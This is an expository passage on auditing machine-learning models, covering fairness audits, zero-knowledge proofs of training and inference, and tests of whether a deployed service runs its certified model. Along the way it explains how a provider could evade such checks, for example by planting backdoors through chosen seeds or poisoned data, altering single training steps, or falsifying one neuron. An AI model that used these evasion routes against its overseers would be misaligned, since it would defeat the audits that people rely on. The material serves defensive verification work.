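For flexible models, choosing the questions carefully doesn't help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a provider whose models can produce any pattern of decisions on a finite set of possible applications. Let s₁ and s₀ be the shares of each group's applications that the regulator audits. The difference between the highest and lowest gaps that the provider could have afterwards is

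2 − (s₁ + s₀)

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a difference of 2 means the audit has ruled nothing out. If the regulator audits 400 of 2,000 applications, a fifth of each group, the difference is still 1.6. The formula depends on how many applications the regulator chooses from each group but not on which ones, so no way of choosing them works better than random sampling. The same is true when the regulator doesn't know what class of models the provider uses.

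Few real models can produce every possible pattern, but many large ones can fit any answers on a moderately sized set and remain accurate elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for such models.

They also tested 500 configurations of four common types of model, with audits covering a tenth of the data. On a dataset of 22,268 people's incomes, linear models left the provider very little room to change the gap, while some tree-based models left it almost the full range of 2. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely and became harder to audit. A regulator could therefore make audits more meaningful by requiring lenders to use simple models, though this might reduce accuracy.

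### How far the gap can grow

A regulator may care less about the full range of possible gaps than about how much worse the discrimination can get. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate this for a provider that can deploy any model consistent with the audit. Let B be the number of applications the regulator can check, and s_max the size of the larger group. Let N now stand for the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the provider reversed them, namely refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other. Whichever applications the regulator chooses, the provider can increase the gap by at least

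(N − B) / s_max

as long as N is larger than B.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the model approves 60% of one and 50% of the other. The provider could widen the gap by reversing 400 refusals in the favoured group and 500 approvals in the other, so N = 900. If the regulator checks 400 of these 900 decisions, the provider can still reverse the other 500 and widen the gap by 50 points, from 10 to 60. The regulator would have to check all 900 to prevent any increase.

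A random sample of 400 would include only about 180 of the 900 and allow the gap to rise by about 72 points, whereas choosing the applications carefully limits the rise to 50. This is consistent with the theorem that no strategy beats random sampling, because the theorem concerns the total range in which the gap can move. That range is 160 points in both cases. The gap can rise by 72 or fall by 88 with the random sample, and rise by 50 or fall by 110 with the targeted one. Targeting the harmful changes leaves the provider more room for changes in the opposite direction, which may not worry the regulator.

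However, a targeted audit set estimates the model's current gap poorly. Verma and colleagues show that, in this example, if the set must contain equal numbers from each group and reproduce the size of the gap to within 5 points, the provider can increase the gap by at least 67 points.

These figures apply to a provider that can reverse any unaudited decision. In experiments, Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression model or small neural network that still agreed with the audit, and the increases in bias were consistently smaller than the theoretical limit. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, auditing more than about 50 people left very little room for manipulation. A provider could come much closer to the limit by using a more flexible model or adding a list of exceptions to a simple one.

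The limits in both papers apply to a provider bound only by its recorded answers. A commitment to the model itself binds the provider on every application, as long as someone also checks that the deployed service still uses that model.

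## Auditing the training run

A commitment fixes which loan model the provider has, but it doesn't show where the model came from. The bank's contract may specify 30,000 loan records and a training program, yet the provider could have set the weights by hand, skipped part of the training or added records it had no right to use. A proof of training is meant to rule out such deviations with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model is what the agreed program produces from the committed data.

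### What the proof establishes

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, state the claim exactly for XGBoost, a popular program that builds a model out of many small decision trees. For programs that use random numbers, the claim also needs a seed s, a short random string from which the program derives all the others. The provider then proves that it knows a dataset D, a seed s, a model h and random strings ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ for which

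com_D = Commit(D; ρ₁), com_s = Commit(s; ρ₂), com_h = Commit(h; ρ₃) and h = Train(D, s)

The auditor sees only the three commitments and the program Train. A provider that doesn't know values satisfying all four equations has only a tiny chance of passing.

The equations hold even if the records in D are forged, Train is a harmful program, or the provider chose s to suit itself. The auditor also still needs fresh data to measure the error rate.

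The last equation has to hold exactly, but training programs usually use floating-point arithmetic, and its results can vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding. Melissaris and colleagues therefore rewrote XGBoost to use whole numbers with a fixed scale, so that every honest run gives the same result. The rewritten version's accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the standard version's. The provider must deploy the whole-number model, because the proof doesn't cover any other.

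### A proof, step by step

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Each step calculates how the model's error on a small batch of records would change if each weight changed slightly, then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present ZkAudit, which proves that a training run followed these steps.

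1. The provider commits to each record separately, sorts the commitments and publishes the list.
2. A public source of timestamped random bits determines the order in which training visits the records.
3. Starting from random weights or a published model, the provider proves for each batch that the new weights follow from the old ones.
4. The provider publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

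A model with a single weight is enough to show what step 3 involves. Let w = 0.5, and let the model predict w·x. For a record with x = 2 and correct answer y = 2, the prediction is 1 and the error w·x − y is −1. Half the squared error changes with w at the rate g = (w·x − y)·x = −2. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the new weight is

w′ = w − η·g = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

The provider proves that this arithmetic is correct, that x and y come from the committed record, and that the previous step ended with a weight of 0.5. In a deep network, the rates for the early layers depend on those for the later ones, so the proof must cover both a forward and a backward pass through the layers.

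Whole numbers make small updates awkward. With a scale of 1,000, an update of 0.0007 is 0.7 of a unit, and rounding down would lose it. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest unit instead. To show that b is a/c rounded in this way, the provider supplies a remainder r and proves

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 18/5, this becomes 41 = 10·4 + 1, so b is 4, whereas rounding down would give 3. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest unit improved accuracy by up to 11%. Finer scales increase proving time, which rose from 47.5 to 328 seconds in a test on a single image as the scale grew from 4,096 to 32,768.

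After a long run, the auditor would have thousands of these proofs to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with Kaizen, a system that combines the proofs as training proceeds. Let Cₜ be the commitment to the weights after step t. The proof for step t shows that the program leads from Cₜ₋₁ to Cₜ and that the provider holds a valid proof for Cₜ₋₁. Accepting the last proof therefore means accepting every earlier one, so the auditor checks a single short proof, however long the run was.

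In return, the provider must prove at every step that the previous proof passes its check, which itself takes substantial computation. Kaizen's proof system keeps this overhead low, and the provider's work is 43 times as fast as with generic methods of combining proofs.

The commitments can also be used for audits after training. In ZkAudit, an auditor can propose any function of the data and the model, and the provider publishes the result with a proof. A regulator could ask how many records from one district carry the label "default" without seeing any borrower's file. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

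### What proving a full run costs

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) reported a proof of training for logistic regression, which adds up weighted fields and converts the total into a probability. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) combined step-by-step proofs for recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time and could suit a list of past payments.

| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof | Checking time |
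|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* | Logistic regression, 262,144 records with 1,024 fields | Whole run: about 1 hour of preparation, then under 10 min | Under 350 MB | About 1 hour of preparation, then under 30 s |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image network, 10 million weights | 22 min per step of 16 images | 1.36 MB | 0.10 s |
| SUMMER, by Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 s per step | 165 KB | 0.02 s |

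The proof sizes and checking times for Kaizen and SUMMER cover the whole run, but the proving times are for one step. Proving 10,000 steps would take roughly 8 days with SUMMER and 153 days with Kaizen. Proving a million steps would take more than two years with SUMMER. These estimates assume that every step takes the same time to prove and that the provider proves the steps one after another.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques. Their "proof of training" proves only how well the finished model scores on texts that the auditor picks after the commitment, as in commit-sample-prove. Generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations they measured. Checking it takes less than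 half a second. But the auditor learns nothing about which data or program produced the model.

A loan model can be much smaller. On a public dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, ZKBoost proves the training of 100 trees in 22 minutes over a fast local network, or 38 minutes over a slower connection. The proof is this fast because it starts from the finished trees instead of rebuilding them. It runs every record down every tree, adds up the statistics in each leaf, and checks that each split is the one XGBoost would have chosen. The provider and the auditor exchange 61 gigabytes. Because the proof is interactive, it convinces only the auditor who takes part, so a bank and a regulator that don't trust each other would each have to run it.

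### Proving only that the model is near the optimum

Some training programs look for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error function, and every honest run ends close to that point. For these programs, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prove that the final model is close to the lowest point without checking the training steps. The size of the statement to be proved doesn't depend on the number of steps.

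A textbook inequality shows why this can be cheap. Let L be the error function, h the provider's weights and h* the optimal ones, and suppose that L curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Then

‖h − h*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(h)‖ / μ

where ∇L(h) is the list of rates at which the error changes with each weight. The provider can calculate it in a single pass over the committed data. If its length is 0.001 and μ is 0.01, the model lies within 0.1 of the optimum, even though nobody has calculated the optimum itself.

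With this method, the auditor trusts the proof system and the data, but not the seed or the order of the records. A model outside the permitted distance passes only if the provider breaks the proof system. The provider can choose any weights within that distance. In a logistic regression, a shift of 0.1 in the weights can move an applicant's score by at most 0.1 times the length of the applicant's feature vector, so only applicants near the cut-off could get a different decision.

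The method suits logistic regression but not neural networks, whose error functions have many low points.

### Rechecking a random share of the steps

An auditor with enough computing power and access to the data can recheck some steps directly. The provider commits to the weights after every step, and the auditor then picks steps at random and repeats them. If each step has a probability p of being picked and the provider altered k steps, the provider escapes with probability

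(1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered steps | Chance of escape, 1% rechecked | Chance of escape, 10% rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically zero |

The first row is the most worrying because a single altered step can replace the whole model. Random rechecking limits how many steps the provider can alter but not how much damage each one does, so it works well against a provider that slips bad records into hundreds of batches but poorly against one that swaps the weights once. An auditor could reduce this weakness by also requiring proof that no step moved the weights by more than a small amount, which would force the provider to spread a swap over many steps.

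*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a way to reduce the computation needed to recheck the training of large models. A separate program runs alongside the training and signs a record of every step, with short fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. The program uses the record itself to determine whether to repeat the step, so the provider can't know beforehand which steps are safe to alter. With 1% of steps repeated, training a model with 2 billion weights took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

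The auditor has to trust this witness program, which runs on the provider's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the provider can't imitate or modify it. They note that a zero-knowledge proof of the witness program's own execution could replace this assumption, though this would be slower. The auditor must also count an abandoned run as a failure. A provider that alters 100 steps escapes detection 37% of the time, so if it could abandon runs and retry without penalty, it would need fewer than three attempts on average.

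The fingerprint is another weak point. It multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random vectors, and it is much shorter than the list of weights, so some changes leave it untouched. If the fingerprint of two weights were simply their sum, for example, adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other would not show. When a change is hidden in this way, repeating the step exposes it only if the witness program happens to compare one of the altered weights, and it compares just one weight, chosen at random. If the change affects 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the chance of catching it in a given step is

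0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000

or 5 in a billion. The proved guarantee is therefore very weak against a provider that can construct such changes. The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint still gave away every altered model they report.

### Sharing the work among several trainers

A manipulation made early in training may also fade as later, honest steps change the weights. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) use this effect in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, which studies a setting where the model's owner hires several trainers and picks one at random for each step. They prove that rechecking some of the steps and penalising trainers caught cheating drives an attacker's chance of success towards zero. In their experiments, rechecking 10% of the steps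 was enough to suppress backdoors without reducing the model's accuracy.

How long an attack takes depends heavily on how much of the attacker's progress the honest steps undo. Suppose the attacker controls a fifth of the training steps and needs ten to plant a backdoor. If honest steps leave its progress intact, it succeeds after 50 training steps on average. If a single honest step erases all its progress, the attacker needs ten steps in a row, which takes about 12 million training steps on average. Real networks fall between these two cases.

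Seddik and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end, since an attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and leave no time for the backdoor to fade. A bank with a single provider can't rely on this defence, because the provider does all the training and decides when to stop.

### A proposal for the largest models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for checking training runs that cost around $100 million. The provider would commit to its data, starting weights and training specification, and then publish fingerprints of intermediate results during the run. The auditor's devices would record fingerprints of the traffic between the provider's computers. Without these traffic records, the provider could make up a consistent set of numbers for a run that never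 took place.

The auditor would later pick steps and individual numbers within them, and the provider would prove in zero knowledge that those numbers are correct. If at least 1% of the numbers in a sampled result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them misses the error with probability at most 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10²⁰. A provider is much more likely to escape detection if it alters fewer numbers, or alters only steps that the auditor never samples.

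Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. They list 13 unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass. Kaizen and SUMMER have produced such proofs for models with 10 million and 12 million weights, respectively, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say nobody has done so for a model with a million or more. Both use whole-number arithmetic, while the proposal needs proofs about the floating-point calculations that the hardware performs.

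### Choosing the random numbers together

A provider that proves every training step may still be free to choose the random seed. It can hide an undetectable backdoor in the random numbers, or bias the model without any cryptography. If one honest run in a thousand produces a model that refuses far more people from one district, the provider can train with a few thousand seeds, pick such a model and truthfully prove how it trained that one.

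The provider and the auditor can prevent this by choosing the seed jointly. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to certify differential privacy. The training program it certifies limits how much any one record can influence the weights, and adds random noise at every step to mask the remaining influence. Noise makes the model less accurate, so a provider choosing the seed alone would have a motive to look for one that produces very little noise.

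1. The provider picks a random string k and sends the auditor a commitment to it.
2. The auditor picks a random string r, signs a hash of the commitment and r, and sends the provider r and the signature.
3. The provider calculates the seed s = k ⊕ r, which has a 1 wherever k and r differ and a 0 wherever they agree.
4. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the training used s, without revealing s or k.

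With k = 1011 and r = 0110, the seed is 1101. The provider must commit to k before seeing r, so it can't choose k to produce the seed it wants. To get 0000, for example, it would have needed k to equal r. The auditor can't control the seed either, because the commitment hides k. The seed is therefore random as long as at least one side chose its string at random.

If the auditor chose the seed alone, they would know it and could recalculate the noise and use it to learn about borrowers' records. A dishonest auditor could also pick a seed that made the provider look bad.

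The provider must also commit to the data and agree on the program before it learns r, as it does in Confidential-DPproof. Otherwise it could keep the seed and change one record at a time until it liked the resulting model. It could also claim that a computer had crashed and ask for a new r. A thousand restarts would give it as much choice as a thousand seeds, so the auditor should count every exchange as an attempt and limit the number of attempts.

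If these rules hold, the finished model is one that the agreed program could have produced from that data using random numbers that nobody controlled. The provider therefore can't plant a backdoor through the random numbers, though it can still plant one through the data or the program.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Confidential-DPproof trained a model with 91% accuracy and a certified ε of 0.55 in about 100 hours. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite another case where testing from outside could show only that ε was at least 1.6, while the proved upper bound was 8. Their certificate has a small gap because the program shuffles the records and splits them into batches, which doesn't fully match the random sampling the privacy calculation assumes.

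In *VeriDP*, Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026) point out that only the auditor who took part can check a Confidential-DPproof certificate, and that the proof grows with the number of training steps. Their system combines the proofs step by step, as Kaizen does. The combined proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes, and anyone can check it in 2 to 5 milliseconds.

### Where the records come from

A proof of training takes the committed records as given, so it does not rule out poisoned data, such as good borrowers relabelled as defaulters. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name data poisoning as one of ZkAudit's two major limitations.

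Copying records can also weaken a borrower's privacy. Confidential-DPproof's guarantee covers a change to one record. With ε = 0.55, and ignoring the small term δ, such a change makes any outcome at most 1.7 times as likely. If the provider enters the same borrower 20 times, the standard calculation multiplies ε by 20 and the limit rises to e¹¹, or about 60,000, which gives that borrower no real protection. The certificate remains valid because the program treated each copy correctly.

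Signed records, the fix suggested for privacy audits, would help with both problems. The bank could sign each loan record together with a serial number, so that the provider could also prove that it used no record twice. Confidential-DPproof's proof already includes a check of the auditor's signature on the exchange that produced the seed. Extending this to the data would require one signature check per record, or 30,000 for the bank.

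Signatures stop the provider from inventing, altering or repeating records, but not from leaving some out. The provider could drop every borrower from one district who repaid, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. A bank that supplies the data itself can prevent this by making the commitment to the whole dataset, so that the provider has to train on all of it. Signatures also don't guarantee that the records are accurate. If the bank's staff had recorded late payments more strictly for some customers than for others, the bank would be signing biased data.

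*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a model on stolen customer records. The bank publishes a commitment to its dataset before training. The company later proves, for each record it used, whether it belongs to the bank's set, without showing the record to the auditor. Each check takes about 4.5 milliseconds and adds 20 kilobytes to the proof. At that rate, checking 30,000 records would take a little over two minutes and add 600 megabytes, not counting the proof of the training steps.

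The check tests for exact matches, so a thief who changed every income by one dollar would apparently avoid detection. It is more useful when a contract requires all the training records to come from an authorised set, because altered records then fail the check.

Sharma's protocol also has a gap that would let a dishonest provider train on one dataset and have the auditor check another. It uses one commitment to the data for the training steps and another for the membership checks, and nothing forces the two to contain the same records. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

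*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) lets several banks train a model together without pooling their data, and proves that each bank's training and the merging of the results were done correctly. A trusted auditor vouches for the authenticity of the data, so the guarantee depends on how well the auditor inspects the records. For a small image network, one round of training takes about 150 seconds to prove, and the proof is 70 kilobytes.

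### When the provider writes the training program

The equation h = Train(D, s) holds for any program Train, and a bank without expertise will probably let the provider write the program. The provider could declare an error function that counts a wrongful refusal in one district as a tenth of a mistake. This would be visible in the code, but somebody would have to read it and understand the consequences.

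A program could even satisfy the equation by ignoring the data and outputting weights stored in its own code. Liu and Sharma guard against this by limiting the program's length, so that it has no room for a hidden dataset or model. They also give the auditor the starting weights, since a provider could otherwise begin with a model it had already manipulated. However, the length limit does not rule out short harmful rules, such as a line that relabels everyone from one postcode.

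Secrecy makes the program harder to judge. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues consider a limitation because providers may want to protect it. The proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the whole training specification private and would show the auditor only a hash of it. This protects trade secrets, but the auditor could confirm only that the provider followed the specification, not whether the specification was reasonable.

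The bank is better off choosing the program itself. For a loan model, it could require a published version of XGBoost and fix the number of trees, their depth and the other settings before the provider sees the data. If the provider needs to tune the settings, the contract can define the search as part of Train, so that the proof covers every setting the provider tried and the rule for choosing among them. The proof would take longer with each setting tried, but the provider could no longer train many models in private and prove only the one it preferred.

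## Checking that the deployed service runs the audited model

Even after a regulator has certified the loan model and signed the commitment to its weights, the provider could answer applications with a different model, which would make the certificate useless to the applicants. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of companies that resell access to language models, in which 11 of 24 tested services failed an identity check. Some customers who asked for GPT-5 got answers from a small open model.

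### Proving a single answer

For any one applicant, the provider can settle the matter with a zero-knowledge proof of inference. Let com be the certified commitment, x the application and y the answer. The provider proves that it knows weights h and a random string ρ for which

com = Commit(h; ρ) and h(x) = y

The applicant checks the proof without seeing the weights. The proof shows that the answer they received is the one the certified model gives. It doesn't show which model the provider's computers ran, but that hardly matters to the applicant.

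The computation needed for a proof depends on the size of the model. A loan model of 100 decision trees, each six comparisons deep, makes only 600 comparisons per application, so a provider could plausibly prove every decision. A large language model that reads the applicant's letters and accounts does billions of calculations for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

Proofs for these models have become much faster to produce. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as the run, and the proof costs about 6 cents at public prices. Proofs are slow on ordinary processors, even for old models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest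 GPT-2 model on 16 tokens.

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a provider would leak its secret weights after about 20,000 of them. Solberg recommends Sable for open models and for auditors who can handle proofs of over 100 megabytes. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400 billion weights and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. But by default each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling used to choose tokens.

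Both systems replace the original model with a whole-number version. In Sable's main test, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions, although two other models' scores on standard exams fell by less than 2 percentage points after conversion. The regulator should therefore audit the whole-number version, as with proofs of training.

### Checking a random sample

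If proving every answer costs too much, the regulator can ask for proofs of a random few. Suppose a share r of the answers differs from what the certified model would give. As with random test applications, the chance that k randomly chosen proofs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

The regulator needs about 3/r proofs for a 95% chance of detection, however many customers the service has. That is 60 proofs if r = 5% and about 3,000 if r = 0.1%. At Sable's price, 3,000 proofs would cost less than $200.

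Random sampling works well against a provider that wants to save money, because it has to substitute the model often to save much. It fails against a provider that targets one customer, perhaps to settle a grudge or return a favour, because one substitution is enough. If the provider handles 100,000 applications a month and uses another model for one of them, a sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including that application.

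The remedy is to let applicants and the bank choose some of the checks. Any refused applicant could have the right to demand a proof for the decision on their application. An applicant who benefited from a corrupt approval won't complain, so the bank should also be able to demand proofs, for instance for every large loan and every early default.

### Commit first, select afterwards

If the regulator announces its selection in advance, the provider can use the certified model for those applications only. Choosing afterwards isn't enough either if the provider keeps an editable log. It could run the certified model on the selected applications, replace the answers in the log and prove the new ones, although the applicants had received different answers. The order should therefore be:

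1. The provider answers each application and gives the applicant a signed receipt.
2. At the end of the day, it commits to the complete list of applications and answers.
3. The regulator selects entries at random.
4. The provider proves that the certified model gives the listed answers.

For step 2, the provider can use a Merkle tree. The provider hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it publishes. With 100,000 entries, the provider can show any applicant that their entry is in the tree by sending 17 hashes. An applicant whose entry is missing or differs from their signed receipt can use the receipt as evidence.

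Sometimes no regulator is present to choose which answers to check, so a hash of the commitment determines the selection. A dishonest provider can then keep changing the random string in its commitment until the selection misses every false answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. On that assumption, keeping the provider's chance of escaping detection at 5% when r = 5% takes about 920 proofs instead of 60.

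FlashProve-Next applies this kind of sampling within a single reply. The provider runs its normal service, then proves in zero knowledge that randomly selected pieces of the computation were correct to within rounding error. By default, the system takes 315 samples and guarantees only that less than half of the computation was wrong and less than half of the tokens broke the rule for choosing them. Lowering both limits to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly the whole computation. But a provider could reverse a loan decision by changing one word, from "approve" to "refuse", without coming near either limit.

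### IMMACULATE: random audits of inexact replies

Even an honest provider often can't reproduce a language model's reply exactly. Fast hardware rounds slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change one token and then everything that follows. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how far a reply departs from an ideal calculation. The provider first commits to a high-precision reference version of its model.

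1. While writing each reply, the provider records the scores it gives to the possible next tokens. It sends the user a commitment to these scores along with the reply.
2. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, waits for the reply, and only then asks for a proof.
3. The provider runs the reference model along the same sequence of tokens and proves how much its probabilities differ from the recorded ones at each step.
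4. The auditor flags the reply if the difference is large at too many steps.

One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the recorded probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 and the reference ones are 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is 0.15. For a model with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the provider ran the model as advertised, 1.7% when it used less precise arithmetic, and 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights.

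Single replies give weaker evidence. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the auditor flags 42% to 99% of replies from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those produced with less precise arithmetic. Guo and colleagues assume a detection rate of 1% and a provider that cheats on 10% of requests. Each audit then has a 0.001 probability of catching the provider, and 3,000 audits have a 95% probability of catching it at least once.

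That figure applies if a single flag counts as proof of cheating. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest tolerating up to three flags in a day of 3,000 audits. The same cheater then has about a 35% chance of exceeding the limit on any given day, so catching it with 95% probability takes a week. If it cheats on only 1% of requests, it will exceed the limit about once in ten years. Pooling the results over a month makes cheating at this lower rate much easier to detect, because the cheater would collect about nine flags on average and an honest provider fewer than one. A monthly limit of five would catch the cheater 88% of the time and accuse an honest provider less than once in 2,000 months.

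Recording the scores slows the service by 1% or less. Proving an audited reply takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, which is practical because audits are rare. These times come from a prototype that, instead of using a zero-knowledge proof, did the checking inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which the computer's owner supposedly can't tamper with. Guo and colleagues present the framework as needing no trusted hardware, but anyone relying on the prototype has to trust that processor.

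The framework also assumes that the provider cheats only to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't tell the auditor from other users. None of the few thousand honest replies in the tests triggered a false alarm, so Guo and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate by extrapolating from the most extreme replies. Because the auditor counts how many steps look wrong, one altered word in a long reply may go unnoticed.

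### Opening parts of the computation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the cost of each proof instead of the number of proofs. Their protocol, from March, uses the execution trace, which is the list of values that all the neurons in a network take for one input. The value of neuron j depends on the neurons i that feed into it:

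aⱼ = φ( Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ )

Here wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If two neurons with values 2 and 1 feed into a third with weights 0.5 and −0.3, the third neuron's value must be 0.7.

1. The provider has already committed to the certified weights. With each answer, it also commits to the whole trace, using a Merkle tree.
2. The client sends a random number, which determines a path from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer.
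3. The provider reveals the values and weights needed to recalculate each neuron on the path.
4. The client checks them against both commitments and recalculates each neuron.

If the provider knew the path before committing, it could invent a trace that was correct only along that path. The client follows a path because checking isolated neurons worked poorly in experiments. The models differed mainly in their late layers, so a check in an early layer often passed even when the output was wrong.

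Anchuri and colleagues prove a property they call other-model soundness, which covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. The provider's chance of passing is at most the probability that the two models give clearly different outputs but similar traces, plus the probability that the test misses a clear difference between traces. They estimated both probabilities in experiments on image classifiers and a language model with 7 billion weights, and the test never missed a model that behaved very differently. They also tried three ways of forging traces, and none succeeded across millions of paths.

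A provider that can falsify the trace freely can do better by changing one neuron in a layer of N and calculating everything after it correctly. A random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/N, so in a layer of 4,096 neurons the client would need to check about 12,300 random paths for a 95% chance of catching the change.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit but say their analysis extends to arbitrary cheating for models with only two possible answers. That seems doubtful for a loan network, because one falsified neuron just before the output could turn an approval into a refusal, and the 1/N limit would still apply.

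The provider can produce these proofs in milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes. But each one reveals some of the weights, so a provider that keeps its model secret would need to add a zero-knowledge layer. The protocol suits frequent checks on a provider that might switch to a cheaper model, but it gives much weaker assurance to an applicant who suspects that someone tampered with one decision.

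### Tests that need no cooperation

All these methods require the provider to keep records and produce proofs. If the provider refuses, an auditor can still compare the service's answers with those of the claimed model. This requires a trustworthy copy of that model, which exists for open models and for models that a reseller offers under the original developer's name. For a private loan model, only the provider has a copy, so the auditor has no independent one to compare against.

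Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that holds for honest providers, and rejects it if the service's answers would be too unlikely were it true. Wang and colleagues test whether the service chooses among equivalent tools (outside programs the model can call, such as several calendars) the same way a reference copy does. The auditor presents 20 situations 50 times each to both the service and the reference copy, and calculates the distance between the two sets of choices. The auditor then shuffles the labels "service" and "reference" within each situation 1,000 times, recalculating the distance each time, and rejects the null hypothesis if the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled distances.

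Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. At each token t, let sₜ be the surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to the token. Let Hₜ be the average surprise to expect there, and σₜ² its variance. The score of a reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at each of 100 positions. An honest reply contains about ten of the unlikely tokens, with a standard deviation of three. A reply with 20 of them has ten more than expected, so it scores 10/3, or about 3.3. The test counts every reply that scores above 3.

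Honest providers can raise all these scores by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's average score is closest to zero, then counts the high scores that remain. It sets the limit on high scores by simulating honest service under 16 to 19 common settings and using the most lenient result. For long replies from one model, the limit was five in 200.

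*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests services that write computer code. The auditor lists the settings that the provider may use, six to nine in the paper's experiments, and runs the claimed model under each. The auditor then compares the service with these runs on several kinds of evidence, such as how the model works through a task and how it answers separate test questions. The test rejects the provider's claim only if no single setting explains all the evidence. Lu and colleagues prove that, if the honest runs used for comparison are representative, the chance of a false accusation is at most 5% under any listed setting, however large the audit.

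| Test | Null hypothesis | False alarms | Detection | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProv | Tool choices match one reference copy | None in 36 comparisons of a model with itself; 1 in 15 with added instructions | All 630 pairs of different models | Passed a service that used the real model for only half of requests |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model wrote the replies under some common setting | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services | With 10% of 200 replies substituted, at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases | In long replies, almost always missed the previous release when it came from the developer's own platform |
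| CertClaim | One permitted setting explains all the evidence | At most 5% by theorem; up to 7.1% measured, within sampling error | With about a quarter of traffic substituted, 71% to 100% | Often misses blends of the model with its predecessor |

### Why honest changes look like substitution

A provider can change a model's answers without changing its weights, for example by adding its own instructions to every request, changing the temperature or switching off step-by-step reasoning. When Wang and colleagues added a single space as an instruction, an older test that compares texts rejected three of five unchanged models. That test had earlier flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, but because it is so sensitive, it is hard to know how many of those 11 had changed the model.

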